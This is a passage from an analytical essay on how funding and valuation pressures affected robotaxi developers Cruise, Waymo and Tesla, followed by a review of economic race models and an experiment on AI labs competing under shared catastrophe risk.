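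Cruise could have afforded a delay. At $2 billion a year, three months of spending comes to $0.5 billion, or about 1.7% of a $30 billion valuation. Under the waiting rule from the real options section, a three-month pause would have been worthwhile if it cut the chance of losing the company by more than 1.7 percentage points, with a higher threshold to account for customers lost to Waymo. Three months of testing probably would not have turned up a case as unusual as a pedestrian thrown in front of the car by another driver. The robotaxis' interference with fire crews was easier to see and fix.

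Cruise could have protected itself much more cheaply by telling regulators everything on the first day. It might still have lost its permits for a while, but it would probably have kept some of the trust it needed to get them back. Safety investment includes being open with regulators, which doesn't require delaying a launch.

### Effects on other companies

If one developer's accident damages the whole industry, its carelessness also harms its rivals. In surveys by the motoring association AAA, the share of American drivers who would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% the following spring, after the Tempe crash (The Verge's *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*). A driver using Tesla's Autopilot system also died a few days after Herzberg, so Uber was not responsible for all of the change.

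Regulators mostly punished the company that had crashed. Arizona suspended only Uber's permission to test, and Waymo and GM never halted their road tests, according to Business Insider. California likewise suspended Cruise's permits but not Waymo's. An analyst at Bloomberg New Energy Finance said in May 2018 that the accidents had shown the downside of rushing to market and prompted some in the industry to slow down (Carrier Management (2018)).

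Investors reacted even less. SoftBank agreed to its $2.25 billion deal with Cruise ten weeks after Herzberg's death, and Uber's own unit found new investors within about a year. Funding for autonomous vehicles did fall by nearly 60% in 2022, according to a report by the venture capital firm F-Prime Capital cited in TechYes' *The self-driving car investment crash, in one handy chart*, but that was the year before Cruise's crash. Robotics investment overall fell by a third in 2022, from $18 billion to $12 billion. Ford-backed Argo AI, which had raised $3.6 billion, also closed that year without having had a crash comparable to Uber's or Cruise's.

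The 2022 slump also makes it hard to measure how the Cruise crash affected other companies' funding, because investors had already left the weaker ones. I expect the effect was modest, but no careful estimate seems to exist.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared reported incidents in the six months before and after 17 events, including the Tempe crash and Cruise's shutdown, and found no statistically significant changes. After Cruise stopped driving, its collisions fell to nearly zero, but reports rose slightly because the media were writing more about self-driving cars. Incident reports are therefore a poor measure of whether other developers became more careful.

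A company whose vehicle crashes bears most of the commercial damage itself, which mainly strengthens shareholders' incentive to avoid an accident. It also gives them little reason to pay for shared safety standards, because a rival's crash may bring their company customers. Waymo was still operating in San Francisco when GM gave up on Cruise's robotaxis.

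## Waymo and Tesla: two ways to fund robotaxis

Waymo outlived Cruise partly because its owner had the money to wait for returns. It began in 2009 as a Google project, and Google and its parent company, Alphabet, paid for everything for the first eleven years. Tesla also sells driverless taxi rides, but it funds them from its car business, and its share price already reflects much of the success it hopes for. If investors' expectations set a developer's pace, the two companies should behave differently.

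### Waymo's slow start and sudden growth

Waymo first took outside money in 2020. That autumn it opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix suburbs.

| Date | New money | Service to the public |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $3.2 billion, the first round with outside investors | Phoenix suburbs |
| October 2024 | $5.6 billion, at a valuation of about $45 billion | Phoenix, San Francisco and parts of Los Angeles |
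| February 2026 | $16 billion, at a valuation of $126 billion | Six metropolitan areas |
| October 2026 | $5 billion loan | 15 American cities |

Outside money did not speed Waymo up at first. When it closed a $5.6 billion round (Heinzl and Ludlow, 2024, *Waymo closes $5.6 billion funding round from Alphabet, others*), more than four years after its first outside round, it still served only three metropolitan areas. Growth sped up later. Waymo tripled its rides in 2025 and went from six areas to 15 cities in the seven months after its February 2026 round.

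That round was the largest in Waymo's history, but Alphabet, its parent, was to supply $13 billion of the $16 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026). The decision to expand faster was therefore largely Alphabet's. By then Waymo also had far more evidence that its cars were safe, and a patient company should expand once it has learned enough. In *Accelerating our global growth* (2026), Waymo promised "unprecedented velocity" and spoke of preparing service in more than 20 additional cities during the year. By October it had added about nine in America, so it was moving quickly but behind its own plan.

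Waymo still enters each place in steps. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes the first steps as mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel. Waymo plans to open in Munich in 2027. It also drove on California's freeways for years before it began carrying the public on them in November 2025. Each step helps Waymo decide whether to take the next, much as each drug trial does for a drug developer.

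Borrowing could make delays more expensive for Waymo. The company first sought $2 billion to $3 billion from private lenders, according to Octus, a credit news service, whose source called it one of the largest such deals for a company without operating earnings. Waymo ended up with $5 billion at 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, Dina (2026) reports in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*. The 5.25 points alone cost about $263 million a year, whether or not regulators let Waymo operate in new cities.

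That is still small beside the company's other costs. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division that houses Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. If Waymo caused the whole loss and made no progress for a quarter, the delay would cost about 1.6% of its valuation, nearly the same as for Cruise in 2023, and the extra interest would add about 0.05%. Under the waiting rule, the loan hardly changes the decision unless Waymo breaks the loan's terms and the lenders gain the power to demand cuts.

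Waymo wants to expand its fleet from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027, and will use some of the loan to buy them (DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It can leave a freeway within hours, but it can't easily recover the money it spends on 16,000 cars. In real-options terms, the fleet order is therefore the decision Waymo has most reason to delay.

### Waymo's crash record

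In February 2026 Waymo reported 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million driverless miles. It compares its own crashes per mile with rates for human drivers in the same areas, which it estimates mainly from police records. Waymo had earlier reported 85% fewer over 56.7 million miles. If the human benchmark stayed the same, it must have had about 94% fewer over the 70 million miles added since. Serious crashes are rare enough that a handful would change these percentages, but there is no sign that Waymo's driving got worse as its mileage more than doubled.

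In the best-known outside check, the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million of Waymo's miles with those of human drivers and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Waymo employees helped write the study, so it is only partly independent. Anyone can count Waymo's crashes, because federal rules require the company to report them. The human crash rate is harder to check, because drivers may not report minor crashes to the police and analysts have to estimate how many are missing.

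The 127 million miles end in September 2025, before Waymo carried the public on freeways or opened service in most of its cities. The figure can't show whether the fast expansion in 2026 made the service less safe.

Regulators have found problems with how Waymo's cars handle unusual situations, which the cars encounter more often as the service expands. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because some cars had driven past stopped school buses, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, was already investigating. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101 without hitting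 anyone, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280.

Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, although California's order applied only there. It had offered them in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo had already halted freeway rides in California over safety once that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Years of testing had evidently not prepared the cars for road works. But the state barred Waymo only from freeways, whereas Cruise, which had failed to tell regulators the whole story of its crash, lost every driverless permit it held there.

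Investors seem unworried. Three weeks after the ban, Waymo was in early talks to let employees sell about $500 million of shares at a valuation of about $140 billion, 11% above February's (东方财富网's *Waymo洽谈员工股份出售计划 交易估值或达1400亿美元* (2026)). An event study can't test this properly, because Waymo's shares don't trade on an exchange and Waymo is too small to have a visible effect on Alphabet's share price. In February, Waymo's $126 billion valuation was about 3% of Alphabet's market value of nearly $4.2 trillion (Fortune 2026). On October 29, Alphabet lost $482 billion of market value in one day, nearly four times what Waymo was worth, and Hong reports that analysts blamed its search business.

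### What Tesla's share price assumes

Tesla earned $787 million, or 22 cents a share, in the third quarter of 2026, and its shares closed at $386.47 on the day it published the figures (苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*). These figures imply about 3.6 billion shares and a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, eleven times Waymo's.

At a required return of 10%, profits at that rate would support about $31 billion of Tesla's market value. Even after adding its $45 billion of cash and short-term investments, about 94% of the market value depends on growth. Tesla could report much higher profits if it invested less, but even if all its research spending had been profit, that share would still be about 90%. Investors are unlikely to expect this growth from the current car business, whose revenue fell 3% from a year earlier. They are paying for robotaxis, self-driving software and humanoid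 robots, but outsiders can't tell how much they are paying for each.

Tesla's profits are shrinking partly because it is spending on these projects. *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (Lambert, 2026) reports that operating income fell 56% as spending on AI and robots climbed. Unlike the managers in Stein's model, Tesla's did not inflate current earnings, presumably because their investors reward growth.

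By the waiting rule, Tesla can tolerate a delay more easily than Waymo. Tesla's research spending for one quarter, $2.76 billion, is 0.2% of its valuation, and the company is in no danger of running out of money. Any pressure to hurry must come from elsewhere, and its chief executive's promises to shareholders are an obvious possible source.

### Austin on schedule, with a person in the car

Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none in 2020. In January 2025 he told investors that Tesla would begin offering paid rides in Austin, Texas, that June, with no one in the car but the passengers.

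Tesla launched on time but did not deliver everything it had promised. It started with about a dozen cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat, and within days NHTSA asked about videos of traffic violations (Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA 'Investigates' Tesla Robotaxis* (2025)). Tesla met its deadline by lowering the level of autonomy, which was much safer than TuSimple's drive with an empty cab.

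In January 2026 Tesla began removing the safety monitors from some cars. On September 3 it put the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, into service in Austin. By the end of that month Tesla's cars had driven nearly two million miles with no one on board to take over, about eight times the total a quarter earlier, so most of that experience was less than three months old.

Two million miles reveal little about rare accidents. American drivers cause about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or 0.024 per two million. Even if Tesla's cars caused deaths at ten times that rate, there would be nearly a four in five chance of no deaths in two million miles. Tesla also learns from customers' cars, in which a person supervises the software, but those drivers catch many of its mistakes, so we can't tell from their record what would happen without them.

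### A pay plan with a robotaxi target

In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan for Musk worth up to about 12% of the company, with more than three-quarters of the votes cast in favor. The plan has twelve parts. Musk earns each part only if Tesla reaches both an operating target and a market value, which rises from $2 trillion for the first part to $8.5 trillion for the last.

| Operating target | Level by autumn 2026 |
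|---|---|
| 20 million cars delivered | Just over 10 million |
| 10 million subscriptions to its self-driving software | 1.74 million |
| 1 million robotaxis in service | About 1,000, by NHTSA's rough estimate |
| 1 million humanoid robots delivered | Early production |
| Eight levels of yearly profit, from $50 billion | Far below the first |

None of the targets concerns crashes. A robotaxi counts toward the million whether or not it is safer than a human driver.

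The plan probably encourages speed mostly through the share price. Tesla delivers nearly two million cars a year, so it could reach the first operating target in about five years without any robotaxis. The matching market value target of $2 trillion is harder to reach. It is about 45% above the October figure, and investors won't pay that for the car business, so Musk has to keep them believing in autonomy.

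Other terms of the plan encourage patience. Market value is measured as a six-month average, so a launch-day jump alone earns Musk nothing, and he must wait at least seven and a half years to own the shares outright. A disaster before then could cost him a great deal. Shareholders approved the plan five months after the Austin launch and six years after Musk promised a million robotaxis, so it can't have caused either.

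### How the market received Tesla's launches

| Date | News | Tesla | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 11, 2024 | Musk had shown the Cybercab the night before, with few details | −8.8% | +0.6% |
| June 23, 2025 | First trading day after the Austin launch | +8.2% | +1.0% |
| June 24, 2025 | Reports of NHTSA's questions | −2.4% | +1.1% |
| January 22, 2026 | First Austin rides without monitors | +4.2% | +0.5% |

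Tesla's shares tend to move about twice as much as the market, so I subtracted twice the index's movement, which leaves about −10%, +6%, −5% and +3%. Changes of 3% or 4% are ordinary for Tesla, so the January rise could easily be chance, and Musk was also speaking at Davos that day.

The June gain is harder to dismiss. It added about $85 billion to Tesla's valuation for a service with a dozen cars, though Tesla lost much of that the next day, after adjusting for the market's rise. The fall in October 2024 may be better evidence of pressure, because investors sold the stock over a robotaxi plan with no clear timetable, and three months later Musk named a month and a city. But he had been setting dates for years, so he may have done this without pressure from investors.

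No published event study seems to cover the Cybercab's crashes. A simple before-and-after comparison of Tesla's share price would not help much, because the crashes were reported during November's sell-off around Nvidia.

### What Tesla's crash reports reveal

Cybercabs had been in eight crashes after about two months of service (Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Calculating a crash rate would require knowing how many miles they drove, and the count includes any crashes that were another driver's fault.

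More data exist for the supervised software, Full Self-Driving (FSD). *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts crashes in which an airbag opened while Tesla's driver-assistance software was in use. In the first nine months of 2026, these rose by 160% on highways, to 536, and by 186% elsewhere, to 414. Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles. Part of the reason may be that the share of miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42% in a year, and city streets are harder. Even so, those extra crashes would result from using the software on more kinds of roads. Tesla estimates that major collisions with FSD occur at about a ninth of the human rate, but its customers drive newer cars than most people and use the software where they trust it.

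Federal records don't settle the dispute. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that redactions limit what the public can learn about those deaths. Waymo lets NHTSA publish its descriptions of crashes, while Tesla has usually asked the agency to withhold them. Reporting more fully can also make a company look worse, so neither has much reason to volunteer information.

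NHTSA has two newer inquiries into the robotaxis. One, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), concerns a petition alleging, on the evidence of three videos, that the robotaxis speed in those zones. The other, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), is an audit of whether the Cybercab meets federal safety standards, some of which assume a car has a steering wheel. American carmakers certify their own cars, so Tesla didn't need approval before selling rides. NHTSA opened the audit on the day service began and sent Tesla 21 requests for information. Tesla asked for more time and got 30 days.

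### Whether each hurried the other

Waymo's owner let it take eleven years to open a driverless service to the public and then grow slowly until its record was strong. Its faster growth in 2025 and 2026 coincided with both more funding and Tesla's entry into the market. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public five months after Tesla launched in Austin, and it raised its largest funding round within two weeks of Tesla's first rides without safety monitors. Tesla had chosen to launch in Austin, where Waymo had opened three months earlier.

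Some of this was coincidence. Waymo and Uber had announced their plans for Austin and Atlanta in September 2024, nine months before Tesla carried a passenger, and a $16 billion round takes longer than two weeks to arrange. Waymo had also kept to a few cities in 2023 while Cruise was expanding quickly, so a fast rival did not hurry it then. Tesla had more reason to react, because every city where Waymo ran driverless cars made Tesla's promises look more overdue.

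Comparing two companies can't isolate the effect of funding when so much else differs between them. Waymo's cars use lidar (laser sensors that measure distance) and detailed maps, which suits opening city by city. Tesla relies on cameras and aims for software that works anywhere, which makes fast expansion look cheap. Texas required no special permit for a driverless car in 2025, while California can change Waymo's permit in a day. Alphabet's founders hold just over half of its votes, so they can ignore impatient shareholders. Musk has been impatient whatever kind of shareholders his companies had.

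A change in funding at one company would be a better test, and Waymo may soon provide one. Alphabet's shareholders have just punished it for heavy spending, and Hong notes that Waymo is relying more on outside investors and lenders to pay for growth. If Alphabet cuts its contribution, Waymo will have to either settle for fewer cars or take more money from less patient backers, while it is still trying to regain access to California's freeways.

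## Race models in which a catastrophe harms every competitor

When a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, California suspended Cruise's permits but not Waymo's. By contrast, if a lab lost control of a very capable AI system, the damage could ruin its rivals too, along with people who had nothing to do with AI. That weakens the argument that a valuable company will be careful, because shareholders gain from caution only if it protects what they own, and a rival's accident could destroy a careful lab as completely as its own would. Economists who have modelled such races disagree about whether the shared danger slows developers down.

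### Why the size of the catastrophe cancels out

Tan models two competitors that can each launch artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any mental work a person can. Tan mainly has America and China in mind, but the algebra is the same for companies. Whoever launches first is the leader, and the other becomes the follower. The model uses five quantities:

- V is the value of the prize, which exists only if the system turns out to be safe.
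- S is the share of the prize that goes to the follower.
- π (pi) is the chance that the system is safe. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe.
- D is what the catastrophe costs each competitor.
- I is the cost of launching, which only the leader pays.

The expected payoffs are

leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The follower launches nothing but suffers the catastrophe anyway, so the term (1 − π)D appears in both lines. When a competitor asks whether leading beats following, that term cancels. Leading is better whenever (1 − S)πV − I is greater than SπV, which means whenever V is above the racing threshold:

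racing threshold = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Whether the launch is worth making at all is a separate question. The leader's payoff is positive only if V is above the break-even threshold:

break-even threshold = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Suppose the follower gets nothing (S = 0), the system has an 80% chance of being safe, launching costs 10, and each competitor would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The racing threshold is 10/0.8 = 12.5, and the break-even threshold is 30/0.8 = 37.5. If the prize is worth 25, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 20. Both would be better off if nobody launched, but each would rather lose 10 than 20, so both try to go first. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

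Doubling D to 200 raises the break-even threshold to 62.5 but leaves the racing threshold at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe lowers the expected payoff from launching without delaying the launch.

The race produces launches at a loss only if the racing threshold is below the break-even threshold. Tan prints the condition for this as D > (πV(1 − 2S) − I)/(1 − π), which can't be right, because neither threshold contains V. Putting one formula below the other and cancelling π gives I(1 − S) < (1 − 2S)(I + (1 − π)D), which simplifies to

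D > IS / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π))

If the follower gets nothing, any catastrophe meets this condition. If the follower gets 20% of the prize in the example, D must be above about 17.

Tan assumes that both competitors would lose the same amount and leaves unequal losses to later research. Unequal losses would still cancel, because each competitor compares its own loss as leader with its own loss as follower. A lab worth a trillion dollars would lose the trillion whether it led or followed. The bank-charter argument that owners with more to lose take more care therefore fails in Tan's model, however valuable the company is.

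The break-even threshold includes only the leader's own loss. Including both competitors' losses raises it to (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, or 62.5 in the example. If people outside the race would lose another 1,000, a launch would be worthwhile for everyone combined only above 312.5. The racing threshold remains 12.5 in both cases.

### Distrust, liability and a shared prize

A competitor that thinks its rival is less careful has an extra reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of a safe launch at 80% and its rival's at 75%, going first cuts the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points. That reduction is worth 5 when D is 100, so the racing threshold falls to (10 − 5)/0.8 = 6.25. Tan attributes this reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

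This extra push doesn't depend on the size of the prize, so it motivates founders more than investors. If D were 200, the push would be worth 10, as much as the launch costs, and the competitor would launch even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan therefore doubts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would slow a race. Competitors would conclude that D is larger than they had thought, and those who distrust their rivals would hurry more.

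Tan also examines two remedies. One makes the leader alone pay an extra amount P if its system causes a catastrophe. The payment appears only in the leader's payoff, so it doesn't cancel, and with S = 0 the racing threshold becomes (I + (1 − π)P)/π. If P is twice D, the racing threshold rises to 62.5, where a launch becomes worthwhile for both competitors together. Tan concludes that this removes the suicide region, but the leader's own break-even threshold also rises, to 87.5, so the gap of 25 between the two is unchanged. The payment does improve the timing of the launch. Tan accepts that no company could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller payment also helps. Setting P at 50 doubles the racing threshold to 25.

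The other remedy gives the loser part of the prize. If the follower keeps 40%, both thresholds equal 62.5. At that point the leader and the follower each expect zero, so their joint payoff is also zero, and neither has a reason to launch before it is in their joint interest. A 20% share delays the start of the race but makes the gap between the thresholds slightly wider than with no sharing.

| Change to the example | Racing threshold | Break-even threshold |
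|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Catastrophe costs 200 instead of 100 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| Rival seems less safe (75% against 80%) | 6.25 | 37.5 |
| Leader pays 200 more after a catastrophe | 62.5 | 87.5 |
| Follower keeps 20% of the prize | 20.8 | 46.9 |
| Follower keeps 40% of the prize | 62.5 | 62.5 |

### What the rival does if you wait

The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if you hold back, a rival will immediately launch an equally dangerous system. Delay then changes only whose system causes the accident, so Δp (the reduction in the chance of a company-ending accident) is zero in the delay rule for a single company.

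Suppose instead that the rival launches with probability q. With S = 0, a competitor that waits expects to lose q(1 − π)D, and the racing threshold becomes

(I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) / π

If the rival is certain to launch, the threshold is 12.5, as before. It rises to 15 if the rival's chance of launching is 90%, to 25 if it is 50%, and to 37.5, the ordinary break-even threshold, if the rival will never launch. A bigger catastrophe therefore slows the race unless the rival is certain to launch, in which case D drops out.

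Waiting is also worth more than in this formula, because a competitor whose rival holds back can still launch later. If that opportunity is worth 10 and the rival is equally likely to launch or hold back, the racing threshold rises from 25 to 31.25. Tan compares payoffs at a single moment and leaves the option value of waiting to future research. The model does include a formula for how safety improves with research time. Under it, competitors who have reached an 80% chance of safety could cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to about 13% with a quarter more research time. If both took that time, each would expect to lose about 7 less, but the thresholds don't include this gain.

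Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. Dung (2025) argues in *Against racing to AGI* that it is not obvious the winner would gain a decisive advantage over the losers. For commercial labs, S is probably well above zero today because customers switch between them readily. Tan's result fits best at the very end of a race, when each side believes that the other is about to launch and that second place is worthless.

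### When labs can watch each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can react to each other by changing speed at any moment, from 0 (a full stop) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises at a constant rate g. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α (alpha) as its own technology improves and shrinks at a lower rate β (beta) as its rival's technology improves.

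They compare two ways of playing. Under "racing", both firms go at full speed whatever happens. Under "pacing", a leader that is not too far above the threshold stops until safety research or its rival catches up, and eventually both firms advance together at the speed of safety research. The outcome depends on λ (lambda), a single figure that summarises how likely a disaster is if both firms race:

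- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable, and the firms can't keep up permanent pacing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

The lower limit on the danger is the extra profit growth that both firms get by racing together. Below it, racing is better even for the two firms jointly. The upper limit is the growth that a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races on. Between the limits, each firm does best by matching the other's choice. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

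In this model, unlike in Tan's, a large enough danger stops the race without any regulator. This is because risk depends on the more advanced firm, so a leader that pauses makes both firms safer until its rival catches up. In Tan's model, a pause doesn't make either firm safer because the rival can already launch and does so immediately.

Even so, pacing faces several obstacles. If safety research is far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing. In the middle range, two firms that each expect the other to race will both race, even though both would prefer to pace. A leader that paces also lets its rival catch up, which would be hard to explain to investors who had paid for its lead.

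Secrecy makes pacing harder. Labs use new models internally before they release them, and Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed delay before a rival sees any progress. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds. When the danger is moderate, pacing may survive only if the delay is short enough, but when the danger is high, pacing can survive any delay because the risk of racing ahead is enough on its own to deter a firm.

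### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race between three labs. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses a fixed 5% of its compute for safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. If there is none, one lab wins a commercial prize, and each lab keeps some value whether it wins or not.

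A lab that finishes a month earlier raises its expected payoff by 2.75%. Of that, 0.25 points come from getting the money sooner and 2.5 points from better odds of winning the prize. Against this, the lab adds to the hazard, the running total of monthly risk, which for small amounts is close to the probability of a catastrophe. But each lab produces only a third of the industry's hazard. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if the same delay by all three labs would cut the industry's hazard by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. In general the hurdle for accepting a month of delay is

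N × r + κ × (N − 1) × z

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ (kappa) measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and z is the share of the labs' total expected value that depends on winning the prize. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and z = 0.5, this gives 0.75% + 7.5%. A rule that slowed all three labs equally would leave their odds unchanged and count the whole hazard, so the hurdle would be just r, or 0.25%.

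| What labs take into account | Compute spent on capabilities | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race as it is | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| A common rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for the length of the race.)

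The share of the danger attributed to the contest for the prize depends on which of the two causes one removes first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that the common rule achieves. If each lab already counts all the hazard it adds, removing the contest cuts the chance from 33% to 6%, which is 39% of that improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates responds three times as strongly to any gain from speed, including the prize.

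Gan acknowledges that these figures come from assumptions. The 18 months, the 75% and the three labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs use half their compute for capabilities, and chooses κ to produce that result. The model can therefore show how strong the contest must be to explain such a race, but it can't show that labs are in one. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls from 65% to 44%. If that chance is below about 12%, or if the race would take less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs use half their compute for capabilities.

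The common rule in the table would also nearly halt capability research, which no lab is likely to accept. A rule that delayed the finish by at most 12 months would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe. The model leaves out labs' income from customers during the race, although a lab that slows down has more compute to serve them. Counting that income would probably make delay more attractive.

If a single lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve. Gan expects that the White House's voluntary safety accord of September 2026 will not slow labs, because it does not limit their speed.

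Adding labs raises the chance of catastrophe, from 53% with two labs to 81% with four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect to lose from AGI overall. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit firms whether they took part or not, so they may as well try to win. The harm from a catastrophe therefore cancels out of each firm's decision, as it does in Tan's model.

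Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a single careful firm can slow the race. If it commits convincingly to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what labs keep anyway, and by speeding up if it is comparatively small, though they do neither at the values Gan chose.

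### A race between volunteers

All of these models assume that players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play a simple race for money and analysed data from 338 players in 172 pairs. Each player ran a company and chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid slightly more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

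The winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

| Maximum chance of a setback | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the players were not. Players' general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict how they played either.

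At 90%, a player whose rival always played Safe could expect about 59 points by always playing Safe and 12 by always playing Unsafe. Against a rival who always played Unsafe, the figures were 5.4 and 6.8. Playing Safe was therefore much better for someone who trusted their rival and slightly worse for someone who did not, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. Distrust could explain why so many people played Unsafe.

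Players' moves partly fit this explanation. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival had done so. But in a further analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless throughout, the effect was less than half as strong as the comparable estimate and narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. In the simplest analysis that included players' positions, those who were ahead played Unsafe slightly more often. Falling behind was linked to more Unsafe play only in a more complicated analysis, and only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these comparisons in advance and describe them as exploratory.

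The experiment's most useful result is that people under competition barely responded to a large change in a risk that was entirely their own. A setback hurt only the winner, so the experiment doesn't test whether a shared catastrophe cancels out. The prize was always 100 points, so the experiment also can't show whether a bigger prize makes people less careful.

### What a bigger prize does

Investors' expectations enter all these models through the prize, but the models treat its size differently.

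| Model | What represents the valuation | Effect of higher expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | V, the value of winning | The prize passes the racing threshold sooner |
| Fudenberg and Koh | How steeply profit rises with capability | With a constant disaster risk, a steeper rise favours racing |
| Gan | z, the share of value that depends on winning | At 25%, 50% and 75%, the chance of catastrophe is 49%, 75% and 81% |
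| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The value of being first, and the money each firm can spend | More money always speeds up AGI, but the effect on danger depends on the size of the market |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | A prize of 100 points | Not tested |

In Gan's model, doubling both the prize and the value that labs keep regardless of who wins changes nothing, because z stays the same. Multiplying all profits by ten changes nothing in Fudenberg and Koh's model either. This matches the delay rule for a single company, in which the valuation drops out of almost every term. A valuation speeds up the race when it depends heavily on beating rivals. Growth value made up about 95% of Anthropic's first-day price, but z is lower than that, because a lab that finished second would still get some of the growth.

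In Tan's model, D is what a competitor loses in a catastrophe on top of the prize. Shareholders in a lab like Anthropic, whose price is nearly all growth value, would lose comparatively little beyond the prize because the existing business is small. Their racing and break-even thresholds therefore lie close together, and a prize in the trillions is far above both. They would favour a launch even without a rival, unless waiting made the prize safer. The trap Tan describes, launching at a loss out of fear, better fits governments, or founders who count the harm to the world as their own loss.

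Investors can also speed up a lab without asking for a launch, by wanting their money back sooner. Gan assumes a discount rate of 3% a year. If shareholders required 10%, the hurdle for a month's delay would rise from 0.75% to 2.5% even without any contest for the prize, so less of the race would be due to the contest. Fudenberg and Koh also find that impatience favours racing.

Shareholders who own several labs have the opposite interest. In Gan's model, someone with equal stakes in all three labs would want the pace set by the common rule, because one of their labs always wins the prize and they bear the whole hazard. Google has its own lab and a large stake in Anthropic, and a fund that buys the whole American stock market holds both Alphabet and Anthropic. Such investors would have to slow every lab at once, since slowing one achieves so little, and competition authorities might well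 treat that as collusion.

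## OpenAI: private funding rounds and safety resources

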